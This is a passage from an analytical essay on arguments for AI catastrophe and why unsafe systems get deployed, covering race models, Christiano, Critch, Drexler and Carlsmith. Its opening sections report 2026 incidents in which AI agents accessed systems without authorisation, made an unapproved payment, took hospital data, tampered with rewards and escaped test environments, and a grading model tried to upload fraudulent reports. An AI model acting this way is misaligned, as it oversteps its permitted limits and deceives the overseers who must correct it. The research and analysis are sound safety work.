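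These cases fit the premise that small failures come first. Models pursued a narrow task, went past limits their developers had set and caused survivable harm. Nobody can fully check the premise, because a later system could still fail in a new way without warning. But an argument for catastrophe that assumed a long record of perfect behaviour followed by a sudden betrayal would not fit the events of 2026 well.

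Developers have a mixed record of noticing problems. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The agent with the cryptocurrency wallet belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and the payment took place on June 26. OpenAI found out in September, and by the time it published the case, its flagship was a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Progress can therefore be gradual in Shah's sense and still be faster than correction. If developers take three months to discover a fault and release a new model in the meantime, that model may already have the same fault.

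Anthropic also missed a case at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases of unauthorised access, but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Shah predicted this kind of thorough investigation, but it took place at least seven months after the earliest of the four incidents.

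In some ways the failures were as easy to recognise as Shah and Garfinkel had hoped. The agents often wrote out their reasoning. The one collecting hospital data wrote several times about whether its actions were ethical, then carried on. On October 6 an OpenAI model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, which is close to the clumsy, visible deception Garfinkel described. OpenAI published the case within ten days.

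When people miss a warning, they lose a chance to learn from it, and if the failure happens in training, it can also make the next failure worse. An automated grader reviewed the agent that took the hospital data and didn't consistently flag its behaviour as a problem. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio explaining that if a scoring program doesn't detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the model anyway, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time.

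### Did the fixes reach the cause?

Both companies added safeguards and slowed or paused some training and releases, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set up monitoring intended to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, with an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI also blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks and built a system that stops a model when it tries to escape from a test. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

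Most of these measures limit what a misbehaving model can do without changing what it tries to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that containment and monitoring don't address why the models acted as they did. A critic writing on the blog thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of its models to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. But he complained that people had come to expect misaligned models and now reacted only when misalignment interfered with a planned deployment.

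Anthropic did look for a cause. It suspected that some of its training tasks had rewarded cheating, or had been impossible to complete without it. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models could cheat on, then ran it through simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

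The experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, and it is the sort of research that Shah expected and the pessimists doubted. It doesn't show that these tasks caused the actual incidents. Anthropic called that explanation a hypothesis and said cheating in training was not the only cause of alignment problems.

The company had begun building tools to catch cheating after an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, turned out to have a tendency to cheat that nobody detected until late in training. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on another model after seeing similar signs. By spring its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, so in April they stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as faulty. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as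 false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in training.

The incidents disclosed that summer happened despite all this work. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour when it released earlier models, and it judged the new cases more serious. So the company had seen warnings, understood them at least partly, spent heavily on fixes and still got a worse version of the problem. This supports Carlsmith's reply that recognising a problem doesn't solve it. An optimist can fairly answer that the problem would have been worse without the fixes, as Anthropic suspects.

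Nobody yet knows whether the repaired training gives models better aims or teaches them to avoid getting caught. Anthropic is alert to the second possibility, so it tries not to reward or punish a model for its written reasoning, which could teach the model to conceal its real thinking. In the spring, however, it found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished that reasoning. It also modified its training monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

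Later models could provide a better test if they behave well when they have real opportunities to misbehave and no sign that anybody is watching. The companies have sensibly removed many of those opportunities by cutting off the models' access to the live internet, so fewer break-ins would be weak evidence that the models themselves had improved.

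## Why might careful people deploy unsafe systems anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the incidents of 2026, but neither company stopped. Years earlier, researchers had offered two kinds of explanation for why careful people might deploy unsafe systems. Some blamed competition, because a developer that takes its time can lose to a faster one. Others thought people could lose control of the world without making any reckless decision, by adopting one system after another that seemed to work.

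### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the race that Bostrom mentioned briefly in his book. Several teams compete to build an advanced AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

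Three more numbers describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* is the importance of skill. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so skill usually decides the race when *μ* is large, and cutting corners decides it when *μ* is small.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

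Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. Both start at complete safety, and one considers cutting *s* from 1 to 0.99. This raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries a 1-in-100 risk of disaster, which lowers the payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team reasons the same way. At *s* = 0.8, a further cut of 0.01 gains 0.008 and still loses 0.005. The teams stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

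Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed completely safe, but cutting corners has lowered its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the general solution is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

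| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make a disaster more likely in all but one of these cases. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as before. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

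Less hostility always helps. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds that, surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two bitter rivals know each other's capability. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it would accept almost any risk to win. On the model's safety scale, where 0 makes disaster certain and 1 rules it out, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which makes a disaster 90 per cent likely. Teams that don't know how close the race is have no reason to go that far. This complicates the case for openness between developers, because sharing progress could intensify a race, but secrecy could destroy the trust needed to end it.

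In the model, a disaster can happen even when every team is rational, knows exactly how dangerous its choice is and would prefer everyone to be careful. But the chance of disaster is highest when people think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A director who would lose money if a competitor won, and would die in a disaster, shouldn't see it that way. At *e* = 0.1, two teams take no risks if neither knows any team's capability. The chance of disaster is about 10 per cent if both know both capabilities, but 39 per cent if each knows only its own, because the scores end up so close together that a little extra care is likely to lose the race. So the model is a reason to expect some corner-cutting between rivals who dislike losing, but its percentages aren't forecasts for real companies.

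It also leaves out customers, courts and governments, which can all make carelessness expensive.

### Why drug companies don't race in the same way

Drug companies also want to sell their products before their rivals do, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this is because established industries have to pay for more of the harm they do. Regulators can punish a careless drug company, injured patients can sue it, and customers can go elsewhere. Industries also set their own standards. Companies still compete, but these pressures raise the minimum level of safety they can get away with.

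A small game shows how this works. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to be careful, with these invented payoffs to the company choosing:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 7 | 3 |

Each company earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and get 3, though both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were careful. Now suppose that lawsuits and fines cost a careless company 2 on average. Carelessness is then worth 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, so a company does better to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. If the penalty is 4, carelessness is worth 3 against a careful rival and −1 against a careless one, and a company does better to be careful whatever its rival does.

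Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, or how likely a company thinks its rival is to be careful. The other four correspond to the numbers in the table: a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone is careless. Liability changes the last two. OpenAI tried to increase trust in 2018 by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead.

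Proponents of the risk argument thought the usual pressures to make products safe were weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge whether a complex system is safe, and its developers may not be able to either. The harm may fall on strangers, or be spread so widely that no court could blame one company for it. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and companies could move to countries with looser rules. If AI capability jumped suddenly, a developer could gain an overwhelming advantage before customers or courts had time to respond.

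Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, has a poorer reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice between them. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. If they are right, promises between AI companies will need similar support from a regulator.

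The drug comparison shows that competition doesn't have to lead to unsafe products. But drug safety depends on testing rules and courts that took a long time to develop, and on being able to trace harm to a particular drug.

Askell and colleagues assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but noted that companies that enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. AI development may also have no end point. Companies that expect to compete for years have more reason to cooperate, because a rival they cheat can retaliate later.

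They also pointed out that a company could be careless unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of spending very little on safety.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a catastrophe of roughly that kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, people adopt a great many AI systems because they are useful, and over years they lose control. He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly defeats humanity, was probably wrong.

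In the first half of his account, Christiano argues that machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure over a short period, and does less for other goals. A system can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep those that succeed. It can't learn by trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody has a quick test of that. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime as opposed to preventing crime, and improving how satisfied people say they are as opposed to helping them live good lives.

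Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. One AI system prevents 1,000 crimes, so reports fall from 5,000 to 4,500. Another prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that victims report only 40 per cent of crimes, so reports fall to 4,000. If officials test both systems honestly but judge them by reported crime, they will buy the second one.

People can correct this mistake once they notice it, perhaps by surveying victims instead of counting reports. Christiano expected such corrections to work for a while. But in his scenario, as AI systems run more of society, finding and fixing bad measures becomes too complicated for people, so they automate that too, and the new systems also pursue something measurable. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers make investors feel influential without giving them any influence.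 People do get richer for a time, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Competition matters here as well, because some states may try to stop, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half concerns systems that seek influence. Like mesa-optimisers, they could do well in training without having the intended goals, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano described this problem across a whole economy rather than in one laboratory. The systems earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, and people rely on them more each year. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear.

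Eventually society depends on so many of these systems that it could not recover if they failed together, and the systems then gain nothing by behaving as intended. Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many others. He also imagined a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

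He added that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a warning shot, a medium-sized failure that persuades them to commit to a real solution.

In Christiano's account, officials and customers only need to judge systems by results and keep the ones that do well, as sensible buyers do with everything else. They don't need to hate their rivals or accept a known risk of disaster. His account answers Garfinkel better than a story about a paperclip maximiser does, because the systems he describes would be worth buying.

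Christiano's account is less convincing about how far things would go. He said he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, though he thought it very plausible that it would by default. History also counts against the first half of his account. Garfinkel observed that since the Industrial Revolution people have relied on more and more measures and pursued them harder, while life has mostly got better. School exams and company profits are poor measures of learning and value, but people notice many of the worst results and change the rules. Christiano has to explain why they would lose that ability, and his explanation depends on AI systems becoming better at reasoning than the people checking them.

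### Would the losses stay small?

Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress, replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He thought economists had already studied the problem in terms of a *principal* who pays an *agent* to act for them. The agent often knows things the principal doesn't and may use this to earn extra, as when a mechanic charges for a part the car didn't need. Economists call these extra earnings *agency rents*.

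Hanson expected the losses from an agent's dishonesty or laziness to grow roughly in line with the value of its work. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value for you and you lose 10, so you keep 90. If a more capable agent produces 1,000 and you lose 100, you keep 900. You would be worse off with the more capable agent only if you lost more than 910 of the 1,000 units. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on principals and agents that supported losses on that scale.

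Hanson also denied that clever agents are especially dangerous. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which in his view makes them infinitely smart, yet the rents that agents collect in these models are typically modest. He asked his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable managers, not worse. He thought anyone who believed AI agents were radically different should have to argue for it.

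The example of the young monarch can support either side. A clever regent would probably manage the treasury better than a stupid one, but could also keep the throne more easily. The monarch's safety depends on other people, such as courtiers and generals, who would stop a disloyal regent. If all the capable people in the kingdom were regents with similar ambitions, the monarch would be better off with less capable ones.

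In 2020, two researchers reviewed the economic literature, consulted several economists, and concluded that the literature didn't settle the dispute. They asked Christiano whether his account required enormous agency rents. He said no, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years and become dangerous only through what they later did with them. Similarly, if a gardener who was paid a fair wage used it to buy a gun and shoot his employer, a model of his wages wouldn't have predicted the shooting.

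For example, suppose people start with 100 units of wealth, which grow by 5 per cent a year, and AI systems control 1 unit, which grows by 20 per cent. After 35 years people have about 550 units, while the AI systems have about 590. People have become richer every year, so no year would have looked like a disaster, yet they now hold slightly less than half of all the wealth. They may still be fine if the AI systems have harmless goals, but if there is a conflict, it matters who controls more.

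This calculation assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn or control it in someone else's name. Hanson expected most of the wealth they produced to go to their owners. Competition might also keep the systems' rents low, because anyone can copy software, while training another skilled worker takes years.

The reviewers found other reasons why the economic models didn't fit. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Nearly all assume that a court will enforce the contract, but a court would be little help against systems that the police and army couldn't control. The reviewers found only two papers in which the agent reasons better than the principal. Small changes in the assumptions also alter the results a great deal, so a result about insurance salesmen may have very little bearing on AI.

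Hanson replied that critics can reject any theory by complaining about its assumptions. That is fair, but only up to a point. The reviewers thought new models could help estimate how much AI agents would earn, and they did not claim that the literature supported Christiano. Garfinkel, who is critical of weak arguments for AI risk, said their conclusion had largely persuaded him.

Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to manage has mixed implications for AI. Agency problems get worse when agents' actions are hidden and when agents can easily coordinate. Both seem likely for systems that work faster than anybody can check, especially if many of them are copies of one model. But agency problems are milder when agents are easy to replace, as copies are.

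Researchers have since begun to apply these ideas to real systems. A reader commenting on Hanson's essay posted the results of a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents based on two OpenAI models overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI researchers recently gave new names to several kinds of deception that economists had already defined. This work supports Hanson's view that economics is relevant, but a shopping task can't show whether the losses would remain limited if the agents ran the economy.

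Hanson assumed that people could keep choosing their agents and benefiting from the choice. Christiano described how they might gradually lose that ability, so the two were partly answering different questions. I think Hanson's argument works against the claim that people would get poorer simply by delegating more, but it doesn't show that they would stay in charge.

### When no single company is to blame

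Andrew Critch linked competition to gradual loss of control in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful systems or organisations exist at once. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon comes back. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away.

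Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that companies use it to replace managers, and those that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies can deal with one another faster than with companies run by people. They mine materials, build factories and write better software for themselves, until they form what he calls a *production web* that needs nothing from outside. The human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone else gets cheap goods.

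By this stage, even the directors can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can easily sue, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

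Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and it ended the same way each time. He concluded that fixing or shutting down one company might not be enough, because others would take over its role. Society would also need to reduce the pressure to produce, or find ways for companies to compete less and cooperate more.

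He applied the same reasoning to war. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. War can follow whether the system retaliates by itself or alerts human officers who have orders to retaliate. Neither country wants war, and the one whose system failed may have tested it thoroughly.

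One commenter on the production web story asked Critch why a company whose AI systems really did what its shareholders wanted couldn't automate just as fast, trade in the same web and earn as much. The shareholders need water to drink, so they wouldn't want their company to use it all. If such companies can compete equally well, competition alone doesn't lead to extinction, and the story also needs AI systems with the wrong goals. Critch's story includes them, because his companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training.

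Even a company that serves its owners faithfully may do damage that falls mostly on other people. If 1,000 companies each take a little too much water from a river, each can truthfully say that stopping would make almost no difference. But people have a long history of dealing with pollution, sometimes well, and they would have strong reasons to act before they ran out of air. So Critch explains well why companies would adopt automated managers quickly and find it hard to go back. He does less to show that the managers would be dangerous. Whether they would be still depends on the alignment problem.

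Critch's managers would rather automate than go out of business, and they can't rely on their competitors to hold back. Unlike the teams in the race model, they don't have to believe they are taking a serious risk. Critch counted races to the bottom on safety as one example of the kind of process he described, but he also cited research showing that industries sometimes race to the top instead.

### What AI companies say about their rivals

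Some AI companies' safety policies now account for careless competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework, though OpenAI was still applying the existing one in *Path to Astra* on September 1. Anthropic used to promise to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company will do by itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot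 commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to stay in line with those recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Its reason, much like that of Askell and colleagues, is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) prefers honesty about such limits to promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

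## How did deployment become a stated premise?

By the spring of 2021, Christiano, Critch and others had given good reasons why people might deploy unsafe systems, but in separate essays. That April, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk, made these reasons part of the argument for catastrophe. His report divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so a reader who doubts that people would release a dangerous system can find the premises that depend on that claim and lower their probabilities.

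### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make plans for reaching objectives, and carrying out those plans. *Strategic awareness* means that this model of the world is good enough for the system to predict, for example, what would happen if it got more computing power or if people tried to switch it off.

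AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat champions at the board game Go, makes plans but isn't an APS system because it models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to pursue some objective.

Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole chain holds by 2070.

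| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
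| 5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises gave a total of about 5 per cent, an estimate he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called his numbers subjective and unstable. His low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent.

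Under premise 3, a system is safe enough if it never seeks power in the situations it actually meets, even if it would in others. Developers can partly control those situations by limiting what the system can do and where it works. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make a system safe in every possible situation, but he was much less sure that this weaker standard would be very hard to meet, which is why he gave the premise a probability of only 40 per cent.

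The $1 trillion of damage in premise 4 equals about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected plenty of warning shots before anything that large, and strong incentives to prevent it. He still gave the premise a 65 per cent probability, because developers differ widely in how careful they are and he was pessimistic about international cooperation. Damage on that scale is still far from the end of human control, and he thought that product recalls, new laws or worldwide bans might stop the problem from growing. None of the premises requires a sudden jump in capability or a single AI that takes over the world.

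Carlsmith splits deployment across three premises. Premise 2 covers the motive, premise 3 covers unsafe systems that look worth using, and premise 4 includes the claim that somebody uses them. Most versions of the classic argument took all this for granted. Anyone who treated premises 2 to 4 as certain and kept Carlsmith's other figures would get 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 25 per cent, which is nearly five times his estimate. Part of the difference is technical, since premise 3 also depends on how hard alignment is. But what people would do, which the critics asked about, clearly matters a great deal to the total.

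### Would anyone need a general agent?

Two years before Carlsmith's report, Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute challenged the idea behind premise 2 in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. When people want a new service, they can use AI systems that specialise in developing AI systems. Together, these services could do everything a general agent could do, so he saw no compelling practical reason to build one.

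One of Drexler's examples was cancer research. Other writers had imagined a superintelligent agent that was told to cure cancer and kidnapped people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody organises medical research as one task. Some people develop laboratory techniques, others model biological systems, and others allocate money or treat patients. Separate AI systems could take over many of these jobs while doctors, patients and regulators still had a say in decisions. Developers could also have several independent systems propose plans and criticise one another's proposals, which is harder to do inside a single agent.

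He also doubted that competition would force people to hand over their most important decisions. Speed matters in guiding a missile or trading shares, so people will let machines do both. But a government can take months over its nuclear strategy and still respond to an attack within minutes. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, Drexler wrote, it can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

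Drexler thought people would probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want to see it done and advanced AI services would make it easier. He hoped that by then people would have other very capable systems to help keep the agents under control. He also acknowledged that somebody might build a system to pursue an open-ended goal such as making money. That is a large exception, since an owner who wants to get richer may prefer one system that looks for opportunities by itself to a hundred services that each need instructions. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions.

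Carlsmith accepted that specialised systems would do much of the work and might help people manage the risk from agents. He gave three reasons to expect strong incentives to build APS systems anyway.

The main reason to build such systems is that they are useful. Running a company, a military campaign or a programme of experiments means choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations with few chances for trial and error. A system that can't do this leaves much of the job to people. Dividing the work among specialised systems doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Carlsmith imagined one system that proposes business plans, a second that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four is trying to run the company, but together they plan strategically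 on its behalf. People could check each stage, but Carlsmith expected pressure to remove these checks as the systems became faster and human review slowed them down.

His second reason is that an agent may be the cheapest system to build, even for a task that doesn't need one. If only flammable tables can be made cheaply, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones. Similarly, developers may find it easier to train one broad agent and adapt it to many jobs than to build a separate system for each. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system from learning about its own situation.

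The third reason is that planning may appear without anyone intending it. Developers might train a system only to predict text, but if planning improves its predictions, training could produce a system that plans, and the developers might not be able to tell.

Carlsmith left a 20 per cent chance that premise 2 was false. He noted that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with a much narrower understanding of what was going on around them than one might have expected them to need. He said it would be a substantial comfort if agents turned out not to be especially useful.

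Developers have since built many agents. The ones that caused the incidents of 2026 came from general models that OpenAI and Anthropic could use for many kinds of computer tasks, so Carlsmith's forecast has proved more accurate on this point. Drexler was right that people would mostly give AI systems limited tasks, but the systems didn't always stay within those limits. The agent that took the hospital data, for example, was only trying to finish a limited task.

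### If planes kept crashing

Carlsmith began his section on deployment by agreeing with the critics. He wrote that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. He said the same of Garfinkel's house-cleaning robot. Selling an unsafe product can also be very expensive. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And anyone who created a virus that could kill everyone would have a strong personal reason to keep it contained.

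He therefore asked about systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy", rather than those that behave badly in front of their developers. These systems do useful work and pass their tests, but would seek power in some situation they will meet later. The comparison with planes is less reassuring here, because airlines would buy, and passengers would board, an aircraft that flew perfectly in every kind of weather except one that no test pilot had met. Regulators had approved the 737 MAX and airlines wanted it, and Boeing paid heavily for the plane's faults only after the crashes.

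Carlsmith treated deployment as a single moment for simplicity, though he recognised that it is often a series of decisions. OpenAI, for example, first gave a few people access to GPT-3 and then offered it more widely through a service it still controlled. Carlsmith also considered *unintentional deployment*, where a system breaks out of testing and gains influence without anybody releasing it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did something like this on a small scale in 2026. The six premises mostly concern systems that somebody chose to deploy, so Carlsmith treated his 5 per cent estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would have added a percentage point or two for unintentional deployment.

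His example of an easy correction was a laboratory noticing that an AI system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting the system down. But OpenAI took months to notice a cryptocurrency payment made by its own agent.

### How a sensible developer decides

Carlsmith used a simple model of the decision to explain why anyone would release a misaligned system. The people in charge can deploy the system, test it further, retrain it or abandon it. They don't know whether it is misaligned, so they assign a probability to each possibility. They weigh the benefits and drawbacks of deployment in each case and compare the result with their other options.

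Their beliefs may be wrong for ordinary reasons. They may have tested too little or have poor tools for seeing what the system has learned. The world may differ from the test environment, and the system may have deceived them. If they have never seen a serious alignment failure, they may not think to look for one.

The benefits of deployment include profit, power, curing diseases, scientific prestige and the excitement of discovery. A developer may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to release its own system before somebody less careful releases one. Some of these benefits are possible even if the system is misaligned, because it may earn money or design medicines for years before anything goes wrong. The reasons against deployment include lost customers, lawsuits, regulation, harm to the decision makers and their families, and concern for everybody else.

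The decision to release a system can go wrong even when no one misjudges the danger. In an invented example, the owner gains 10 if the system works, but it fails 2 per cent of the time. When it fails, the owner loses 100 and society as a whole, including the owner, loses 10,000. The expected value of release is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = +7.8 for the owner, but 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −190.2 when the full social loss is included.

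With these payoffs, the owner gains on average from any release with a failure rate below about 9 per cent, but society gains only if the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Better testing won't close the gap, because an owner who knows the true rate is 2 per cent will still want to release. A law that made the owner pay the full 10,000 would close it, if the owner could pay.

### Why unsafe systems might look worth releasing

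Economists call a cost that falls on other people an *externality*, and Carlsmith compared the externalities of AI to those of carbon emissions. He acknowledged that a large enough AI failure would also harm the people who caused it. In the example, that would make the owner's loss far more than 100.

But one release may add very little to the chance of a catastrophe, even if many releases together add a lot. If fifty owners each release a system with an independent 2 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Each owner would still be right that its own system will probably not fail. Carlsmith also noted that people have often risked their lives for glory, military victory or scientific discovery, so personal danger won't deter everyone.

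Competition makes the decision about deployment harder, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues had already modelled. Carlsmith applied this cautiously because he thought abstract models were a poor guide to what a particular industry would do.

More developers will probably become able to build APS systems over time. They will differ in their values, beliefs and the laws they work under, and bad decisions by only some of them would be enough for a dangerous system to be deployed. Carlsmith compared this with the *winner's curse*, in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of a prize tends to win the auction.

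Suppose five developers have similar systems with a true failure rate of 20 per cent, and the same payoffs as before. A developer who released one would lose 12 on average, so nobody who knew the true rate would do it. The developers estimate the rate at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 per cent. The average of these estimates is the true rate, but the developer who estimated 5 per cent releases its system. Carlsmith added that developers who spend less on safety may make progress faster, so that the least careful ones end up with the most powerful systems. He also accepted that the opposite could happen, because responsible developers may attract more talent and money.

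Usefulness is the factor that most directly answers Garfinkel's objection. Carlsmith agreed that even careless developers will test a system extensively and won't knowingly release one that fails at its job. But he doubted that they could predict its behavior after release from good performance in tests, and he illustrated this with a story about chimpanzees.

Scientists engineer a species of chimpanzee that is much cleverer than people. They keep the animals in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology, cancer treatments and winning military strategies, and will if the rewards are right. But they don't care about helping people, and would take power if that got them more food and entertainment.

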